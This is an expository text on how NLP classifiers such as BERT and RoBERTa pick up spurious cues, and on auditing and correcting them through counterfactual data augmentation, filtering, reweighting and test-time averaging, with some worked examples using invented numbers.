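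BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same data, in which the odds of a contradiction are more than five times as high when "no" or "none" appears and the premise contains "there" or a form of "be". Removing "no" or "none" from 78 such examples lowered BERT's probability for contradiction by 6.8 points but left RoBERTa's almost unchanged.

UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 film-review cues, all groups of opinion words such as "terrible" and "superb". Removing them shifted BERT's average probability by less than one point. But BERT may still use "terrible" when it is present. The edit had to keep the review negative, so BERT could still detect the opinion from the rest of the text.

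The method also cannot determine whether a cue is legitimate. On online comments labelled for toxicity, UNMASK confirmed all ten cues for both networks, including mentions of race and religion. The largest shift, 67 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot", which a toxicity classifier should respond to.

### What a control edit would add

GPT-4o writes UNMASK's probing edits, and it may polish or soften a text while removing the cue. The prompt includes a list of other known patterns that GPT-4o must not introduce, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. A human who reviewed 100 accepted edits found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the cue. But these checks don't cover changes in fluency, length or emphasis. By default, GPT-4o also removes all the verified cues in a text at once, so the shift may exceed what any one of them contributes.

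UNMASK doesn't include a control edit, which would change about as much of the text but leave the cue in place. It compares the shift with zero, but there is reason to expect a fall even if the classifier ignores the cue. The original texts come from the training data and already have the label whose probability UNMASK measures. A classifier tends to be especially confident about examples it trained on, so almost any rewording could lower that probability. This effect can't be large in every case, since some edits barely changed RoBERTa's probabilities. It casts more doubt on BERT's shifts of about seven points than on those of 13 or 15.

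The rules can also be too narrow. In the paper's example, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The program counted the negation as removed because "cannot" isn't on the rule's word list. Errors like this would make the classifier seem less dependent on negation than it is.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show why a control matters. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Merely paraphrasing one sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference between the two rates is within chance. Without that comparison, the first result could be mistaken for gender bias.

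Yang and colleagues' main control is a paraphrase matched for size. Their program measures what share of the text the targeted edit changed, then uses a language model to generate a paraphrase that changes nearly the same share, allowing up to 50 attempts. A statistical test checks whether the targeted edit changes the predictions more than the paraphrase does. When they applied this to an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 comparisons were significant, and about six would be expected at the usual 5% level if there were no real effects. With the same control, a clear gender bias remained in a task where models infer people's occupations from their biographies.

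A control for UNMASK could use the same generator, change a similar number of words and keep both the label and the cue. The existing Python rule could confirm that the cue was still there. The effect of the cue would then be

*p*(label | control edit) − *p*(label | edit that removes the cue).

Suppose a classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 for the original, 0.82 after GPT-4o removes the negation, and 0.86 after it rewords the pair but keeps "not". Half of the eight-point fall would come from rewording, leaving four points for the negation. Double rewriting likewise compares two texts that have both been through the generator. Neither comparison controls for changes that only one of the edits introduces. For example, removing a negation while preserving a contradiction usually means restructuring the sentence, which an ordinary paraphrase may not do.

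Label-preserving edits can also test for a source cue directly. The generator rewords real reviews without changing the opinion or the genre, and a person rewords the same reviews as a control. If only the generator's versions change the predictions, the classifier is probably reacting to the generator's writing.

### HANS and natural counterexamples

Counterexamples test a suspected cue without any editing. The best-known set of this kind is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built to test three faulty rules for NLI:

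- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails every complete clause or phrase within it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

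The researchers wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. A program filled each template with different words to make 1,000 pairs, or 30,000 in total. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Four classifiers trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly perfect when the rules gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when the rules failed. The sentences are somewhat hard for people too, but crowdworkers scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the non-entailed pairs, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the classifiers did so much worse on the non-entailed pairs.

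Among the NLI tests, UNMASK's largest improvement was on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed cues to retrain BERT so that it relied on them less, and its accuracy rose from 52.41% to 64.99%. The improvement came from the non-entailed pairs, where average accuracy rose from about 5% to 37%. RoBERTa gained at most about four points, from 74.48%. The editing model did not edit the HANS sentences, so BERT's better accuracy on them supports the conclusion that it had relied on word overlap.

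Because HANS comes from templates, a classifier can also do well by learning the templates. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to MNLI, most classifiers became very accurate on HANS. When they withheld some sentence types from the added examples, BERT did well on some of the withheld types but scored 0% on one involving passive sentences.

Natural counterexamples avoid this problem but are scarce. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MNLI training examples that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise alone, so a classifier could use another shortcut to classify them correctly. In Ravuru and Srivastava's MNLI test data, 87 neutral pairs contained a negation. BERT got 62% of them right, compared with about 85% of all pairs. With so few examples, the 62% could easily be off by five points.

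Natural texts that contain a cue may differ from other texts in more than the cue. Before editing anything, UNMASK takes examples in which the cue is present but its usual label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than when the cue is absent. All ten NLI cues passed this check for both networks, but the edits confirmed only six for RoBERTa. Either something else in the texts containing the other four misled RoBERTa, or the edits were too few to detect a small effect. For an augmented set, the most useful test compares two classifiers on the same counterexamples, one trained with the copies and one with an equal amount of unedited data.

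### A worked audit with invented numbers

Suppose developers have 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive, and use a generator to write a label-flipped copy of each. The numbers in this example are invented.

The word test reveals no new cues. "Not" occurs in 210 negative and 190 positive originals, and in 425 negative and 395 positive texts in the augmented set, so its *z* is about 1.0 in both sets. No other word has become more strongly associated with a label. The originals average 200 words, the copies with a positive target label 201, and those with a negative target label 202.

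For the source test, the auditor trains a neural network on 1,600 pairs to tell originals from generated copies, then tests it on one text from each of the other 400 pairs, half of them copies. It identifies 368 correctly, or 92%, which is about 17 standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance. The generator joins clauses in a characteristic way, equally often in both directions, which the word counts couldn't detect.

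In the originals, genre predicts the label 80% of the time. A classifier that can tell originals from copies 92% of the time could therefore predict the label correctly about 75% of the time by following genre in the originals and reversing it in the copies. To find out whether the sentiment classifier does this, the auditor replaces "horror" with "romantic" by hand in held-out texts. The probability of a negative label falls by 9 points in originals and rises by 8 in copies. As a control, the auditor changes "film" to "movie" in the same texts, which moves the probability by less than one point. If the auditor had pooled originals and copies, the genre swap would have lowered the probability by an average of half a point, and the classifier would have seemed to ignore genre.

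Finally, the auditor collects 200 real reviews that praise horror films and 200 that praise romantic ones. The classifier labels 81% of the horror reviews and 93% of the romantic ones positive. A second classifier, trained on the same number of unedited reviews, labels 78% and 94% positive. The copies reduced the gap between genres from 16 points to 12, much less than one would expect from the balanced word counts.

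## Reducing the cues that generated text adds

When an audit finds a suspicious word, developers can balance that word across the labels or discard some of the texts that contain it. Both corrections work only for cues that someone can name and count. A generator's overall style is harder to remove, so other methods change the mix of training texts, the order of training or how the trained classifier makes predictions.

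### Balancing phrases found by counting

The 2025 NLI method by Román Jaimes starts with a score for each two-word phrase *w* and label *l*:

score = log(number of times *w* occurs with *l*) × log(*P*(*l* | *w*) / *P*(*l*)).

The first factor is larger for common phrases, and the second is larger for phrases that have the label more often than average. An older version of the score uses the count instead of its logarithm. In SNLI, it ranks "in the" as the top phrase for contradiction because the phrase occurs 33,127 times, although only 42% of those cases are contradictions. With the logarithm, "nobody is" comes first with a score of 8.26, and "in the" scores about 2.2. The top phrases for the other labels are "a human" (93% entailment) and "tall human" (100% neutral).

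gpt-5-mini then rewrites premises so that each phrase also appears with a different label, and two judge models check the results. The classifier, ELECTRA-Small, is a small pretrained network already trained on ordinary SNLI. It trains for three more rounds on a mixture of the pairs and fresh SNLI samples, at one-fiftieth of the earlier learning rate. Román Jaimes calls this mixture dynamic balanced sampling.

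| Additional training | Ordinary SNLI | Paired test | Pairs with both members right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Pairs only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Pairs and fresh SNLI samples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The fresh samples prevented most of the loss on ordinary SNLI without reducing the gain on the pairs. But the evaluation would not reveal a cue that the method had not identified, because there was no premise-only classifier or out-of-distribution test, and gpt-5-mini also wrote the copies in the paired test.

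The design makes two such cues likely. Because gpt-5-mini never writes a neutral copy, any sign of its writing rules out the neutral label, in both training and the paired test. The prompt also requires gpt-5-mini to confirm the hypothesis's details explicitly when the target is entailment. For example, it inserted "tall" before "man" in a premise so that "A tall human standing" would follow. Such edits probably strengthen the link between word overlap and entailment, which a test on HANS could check.

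A named cue can also be a pattern instead of a fixed phrase. *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to find patterns shared by texts with the same label, such as a synonym of "cheap" followed later by a noun. A language model then rewrites the text to fit a different label, but must keep a phrase that matches the pattern, such as "affordable lobster". As a result, the pattern occurs with both labels.

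By the paper's measures, 81% to 94% of the copies kept the pattern, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 98% as having the target label. The paper also reports that only 45% to 71% had lost their original label. That can't be right under the printed definitions, because a copy with the target label has lost its original one. The copies helped most when people had labelled fewer than 70 examples, and helped less as that number grew. Like the NLI method, this method balances the patterns it finds but leaves in place the other patterns the generator adds.

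### Filtering by word statistics

Filtering discards texts that strengthen a cue instead of adding texts to offset it. Wu and colleagues developed a filter based on the *z*-statistic for NLI examples that GPT-2 wrote from scratch. It builds up a dataset in batches:

1. The program computes *z* for each feature and label in the examples accepted so far. The features are single words, two-word phrases, hypothesis length, the ratio of hypothesis to premise length, word overlap and the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT classifier.
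2. For each label, it lists the 20 features with the highest *z*.
3. It rejects any example in the next batch that has one of the features listed for its label.
4. It adds the remaining examples and recomputes the statistics.

The filter rejected about 85% of GPT-2's output, so the researchers retrained the model, rewarding it for SNLI examples that passed the filter and penalising it for the words that had caused others to fail. They then filtered both SNLI and the new output, which gave them 927,906 examples.

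Training BERT on this set instead of SNLI raised its accuracy from 80.3% to 82.8% on SNLI-hard, a selection of test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 90.5% to 88.1%. The same procedure applied to MNLI raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 54.4% to 67.7%.

Retraining the generator to avoid the cues may have helped more than filtering its output afterwards. In one comparison, Wu and colleagues kept all of SNLI and added generated examples until the total reached 1.14 million. BERT scored 81.8% on SNLI-hard with filtered examples from the retrained GPT-2 and 81.5% with unfiltered ones, a difference well within the variation between runs. With unfiltered examples from the original GPT-2, it scored 80.9%.

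Filtering also left many weaker cues. The highest *z* fell from over 400 to about 17, still above the cutoff of about 5 for a detectable bias in SNLI. "Nothing" still had a *z* of 17.0 for contradiction. If it occurred in 1,000 hypotheses, 59% of them would be contradictions, compared with 33% in balanced data.

*FinNLI* (2025) reports a similar result for hypotheses that a Llama model wrote from scratch about financial texts. Before filtering, "influenced" had a *z* of 60.1 for the neutral label, and "may" and "might" were also strongly associated with it. After filtering, "no" still had a *z* of 30.6 for contradiction. A classifier trained on other NLI data did worse on the examples that remained after filtering, which the paper takes as a sign that the filter had removed examples the classifier got right by using biases. The filter may also have removed examples that were easy for legitimate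 reasons, the risk that Schwartz and Stanovsky see in balancing.

Neither study filtered label-flipping edits, which pose an additional problem. If the filter rejects a copy but keeps its original, nothing offsets the original's shortcuts. Developers can avoid this by removing both texts. In the earlier example with 1,000 reviews, "not" appeared in 300 negative texts and 150 positive ones after the generator's edits. Removing 150 of the 200 pairs in which the generator had inserted "not" to make a review negative would leave the word in 150 texts with each label. Other words would stay balanced if the generator had left them in place, but the classifier would see fewer examples in which negation changes the label. The remaining copies would be as recognisable as before.

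### Varying the edits and the editors

Another approach is to vary the edits so that each habit is less common. Joshi and He found that using more types of human edits improved results on MNLI, and Sen and colleagues obtained their best sexism classifiers with a mixture of human and machine edits. Better coverage of the intended feature could explain both results, so they don't show how much variety weakens direction cues.

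In the same example, suppose four generators each write a quarter of the copies. One inserts "not" mainly into negative texts, while the other three insert it just as often overall but equally into positive and negative texts. The *z* for "not" then falls from 7.1 to about 1.8. If all four insert it mainly into negative texts, *z* stays at 7.1, so developers need to count each generator's insertions separately.

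Variety does less to reduce source cues. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that could distinguish five chatbots at once, so a network can learn several styles. Mixing editors can also create a new cue if they divide the work unevenly. If people write most of the positive copies and a model writes most of the negative ones, the model's style predicts the negative label. Each editor should therefore write the same number of copies for each label.

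### Passing all the text through the generator

Developers can also keep a classifier from benefiting from a text's source by using training texts that all have the same source. The classifier in the earlier example uses only genre and source. Genre gives the right label for 90% of the originals and 10% of the flipped copies. It also gives the right label for 90% of label-preserving rewrites and 90% of double rewrites, like those of Reber and colleagues, which reverse the opinion and then restore it.

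| Training texts | Accuracy from genre alone | Accuracy from genre and source |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 90% | 90% |
| Originals and flipped copies | 50% | 90% |
| Originals, flipped copies and label-preserving rewrites, in equal thirds | 63% | 63% |
| Flipped copies and double rewrites | 50% | 50% |

These figures come from arithmetic, not from trained classifiers. In the third row, the classifier can recognise generated text but can't tell a flipped copy from a label-preserving rewrite. Genre predicts the correct label for half of the generated texts, so the accuracy is ⅓ × 90% + ⅔ × 50%, or 63%. More generally, if originals make up a share *o* of the data and the two kinds of rewrite are equally common, the accuracy is ½ + 0.4*o*. Reducing the originals to a tenth of the data would lower the accuracy to 54%.

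The third mixture has two weaknesses. First, genre predicts the label on its own, so even a linear model can use it. With only originals and flipped copies, a model would also need to know the source. Second, the 63% is an average, and genre still predicts the label correctly for 90% of the originals. A classifier that recognises originals can use genre on them, and also on the real texts it classifies later, since those will all look like originals.

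Leaving out the originals removes this opportunity, as long as the classifier can't distinguish texts rewritten once from texts rewritten twice. If it could distinguish them perfectly, it would score 90% again, and if it were right 75% of the time, it would score 70%. A text rewritten twice may well be smoother or further from the original than one rewritten once. One possible remedy is to have the generator reword each original before flipping its opinion. Both kinds of text would then have been rewritten twice, and the last rewrite would always have reversed the opinion.

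This mixture doesn't remove direction cues and can strengthen them. Suppose the originals use exclamation marks equally often with both labels, but the generator adds them to positive texts and deletes them from negative ones. The originals in an ordinary augmented set would halve the resulting difference between the labels, but without them the full difference remains.

The main drawback is that the classifier no longer trains on natural text. Real reviews contain spelling mistakes, slang and abrupt changes of subject that a generator tends to remove, so they will differ from the training data. Passing each new review through the generator before classifying it would restore the match, but this adds a model call per review and another chance to change the review's meaning.

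### Changing the shortcut and keeping the label

A generator can change the shortcut instead of the label, for example by turning a negative review of a horror film into an equally negative review of a romantic one. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach when the misleading attribute is known. It keeps each original text and generates a version for every other value of the attribute. As with flipped copies, a classifier that recognises the rewrites can still use genre. Also rewriting each text in its original genre would close this gap.

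Their experiment with restaurant reviews used a content-based shortcut. They selected the data so that mentioning food correlated with the rating, then had a language model rewrite reviews to mention food or leave it out. The prompt included similar reviews as examples. A logistic regression classifier scored as follows.

| Training data | Ordinary reviews | Reviews selected for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
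| Originals | 85% | 64% |
| Originals, reweighted | 84% | 68% |
| Originals and extra reviews from a simple prompt | 80% | 62% |
| Originals and rewrites guided by similar reviews | 84% | 75% |

Generated text reduced accuracy on both tests when the prompt only asked for more examples, but improved it on the harder test when the rewrites targeted the shortcut. The drop with the simple prompt could come from artifacts, wrong labels or a lack of variety. Logistic regression is worse than a neural network at combining a shortcut with the source, so the 11-point gain may not carry over to larger classifiers.

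Reweighting adds no generated text and therefore no new cues. In the genre example, each positive horror review would get a weight of 5 and each negative one a weight of 0.56, which gives the two groups equal total weight. But the classifier then depends heavily on the few positive reviews. Feder and colleagues show mathematically that reweighting can need many more examples than accurate rewriting when the shortcut is strong.

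They also describe a way to augment data without generating text. In hospital notes, a doctor's writing style can become a shortcut for a diagnosis if certain patients usually see certain doctors. Their method represents notes as lists of numbers and takes two notes from each patient's stay. To estimate how a different doctor would have written the later note, it finds a similar patient whom that doctor treated and adds the change between that patient's two notes to the earlier note. On notes from another hospital, this improved the precision of a classifier for medical conditions by more than seven points and its recall by more than eight. The method avoids a generator's stock phrases, but the calculated lists may still differ from those of real notes in ways that a network can detect.

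In a simulation, Feder and colleagues made the edits less accurate by changing only part of the misleading feature. Augmentation still beat the alternatives when edits made about a fifth of the necessary change on average. But these faulty edits left part of an old cue in place without adding a new one, so the simulation doesn't measure how well the method tolerates new artifacts.

### Training on synthetic data first

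Training on real and generated examples in separate stages is another way to prevent a classifier from using the difference between them. Qraitem and colleagues' image method trains a network first on synthetic pictures in which each background is equally common in every class, and then on real pictures.

However, the background again predicts the class in the second stage, and the researchers acknowledge that the network may relearn the old shortcut. The method relies on the network learning the intended feature well enough in the first stage to keep using it in the second. To reduce the risk of relearning, the researchers combine the second stage with training methods that give more weight to rare combinations of class and background. Two of these methods raised accuracy on the worst combination, averaged over three datasets, by about three points from 70.3%.

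On photographs of faces where gender was a shortcut for predicting smiling, accuracy on the worst combination of gender and smiling was 58.9% without synthetic pictures and 82.3% when training began with a balanced synthetic set. Accuracy was still 69.6% when the synthetic set had the same bias as the real pictures, so almost half of the improvement came from something other than balance, perhaps the extra training pictures. When the image generator's prompts left out gender, accuracy was 77.6%, probably because the generator then produced an unbalanced set.

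No one seems to have published a version of this method for text. Zhang and Pavlick trained on human-written and generated NLI examples in separate stages, but they used the human examples first and didn't flip labels. Román Jaimes's NLI method also begins with ordinary SNLI and mixes in copies later.

A text version couldn't use flipped copies alone in the first stage, because the classifier would first learn the reverse shortcut and then the original one. Using both flipped copies and double rewrites would balance that stage. The second stage would then train the classifier on natural text, which the mixture without originals lacks, and could weaken any direction cues learned in the first stage. But the genre shortcut would again be 90% accurate in the second stage, so developers would need to check whether the classifier had relearned it.

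### Averaging over edits at test time

Matton and colleagues leave the trained classifier unchanged and edit the texts it receives. For each new text, an editing model writes one version for each value of a known shortcut, and the program averages the classifier's predicted probabilities across the versions. If the shortcut is film genre, for example, a horror review would also be rewritten as a review of a romantic film with the same opinion.

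In a classifier that uses the genre shortcut, "horror" adds 2.2 to the log-odds of a negative label and "romantic" subtracts 2.2. Suppose a review has a 73% chance of being negative based on its opinion alone. The classifier returns 96% for the horror version and 23% for the romantic one, which average to 60%. This average is less confident than the correct 73%, but Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with fixed weights always preserves the correct ranking of texts. Their proof assumes perfect edits and a classifier that reproduces the probabilities in its training data.

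Getting the probabilities right also requires weighting each version by the probability of its genre given the opinion. In this example, the horror version should get 68.5% of the weight, because most negative reviews in the training data are about horror films. The weighted average is then 73%, the correct value. Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the probability that the classifier, itself a language model, gives each version's text.

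This estimate requires an "idealized editor", whose choices of length, fluency and phrasing affect the probability of every version equally. Small departures from this ideal can change the estimate greatly, because a language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its words. If the horror version needed one extra word with a probability of 1%, its weight would fall from 68.5% to about 2%, and the predicted chance of a negative label would drop from 73% to 25%.

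A program called Select-CTTA checks a batch of unlabelled texts for such problems. It treats the weights as collapsed if the median weight of one shortcut value exceeds 0.8, meaning that the same version nearly always dominates. It also checks whether the shortcut is strong enough for the weights to matter, and whether the weights change with the rest of the text as they should. If the batch fails any test, the program uses equal weights. Matton and colleagues note that weights can be wrong without collapsing, so passing the tests doesn't prove that the editor is neutral.

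They tested the method on two tasks with six open language models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models graded solutions to mathematics problems, and the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. In the other, they classified people as attorneys or paralegals from their biographies, and the shortcut was gender. The shortcut was strongly associated with the label in training, and this association was reversed in the test. Some models were trained to predict the whole text and the label, and others only the label. The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, where guessing gives 0.5.

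| Method | Mathematics, whole text | Biographies, whole text | Mathematics, label only | Biographies, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Training on balanced data, no edits | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

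Without edits, the models followed the shortcut and ranked most examples the wrong way round. Averaging corrected most of this, and for biographies it matched or nearly matched training on balanced data. The estimated weights worked less well for models trained only on labels, probably because the probabilities these models assigned to whole texts didn't reflect the training data. Averaging made results worse when the shortcut still held in the test, and for mathematics with whole-text training the score fell from 0.961 to 0.725.

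Only the biographies test the effect of the editing model's habits, because a simple program replaced the opinion sentence in the mathematics task. Claude Opus changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender, with instructions to leave everything else alone, including awkward phrasing. Claude Sonnet checked each result, and automatic rules rejected large changes in length. The researchers also used edited biographies to build some of the training and test sets. They included equal numbers of edited texts for the two occupations, so whether a text was edited does not predict its occupation.

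Averaging removes the effect of the shortcut but not the effect of a cue that the editor adds to every version. If the classifier associates the editor's phrasing with positive reviews, it will rate every version too positively, and the average will be too positive as well. Shifting every review's score by the same amount would not change the ranking, but an editor that polishes careless writing more than tidy writing would change it.

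The problem is more serious if the classifier has trained on originals and label-flipped copies and learned to tell them apart. Suppose the program leaves the horror version of a review unchanged and edits only the romantic version, which the classifier then takes for a copy. If it has learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews in originals and "romantic" with negative reviews in copies, both versions push the prediction towards negative, and averaging doesn't reduce the shortcut at all. Passing both versions through the editor would restore the cancellation if the classifier recognised both as copies equally well. Matton and colleagues didn't train their classifiers on label-flipped copies, so their results don't show how often this happens.
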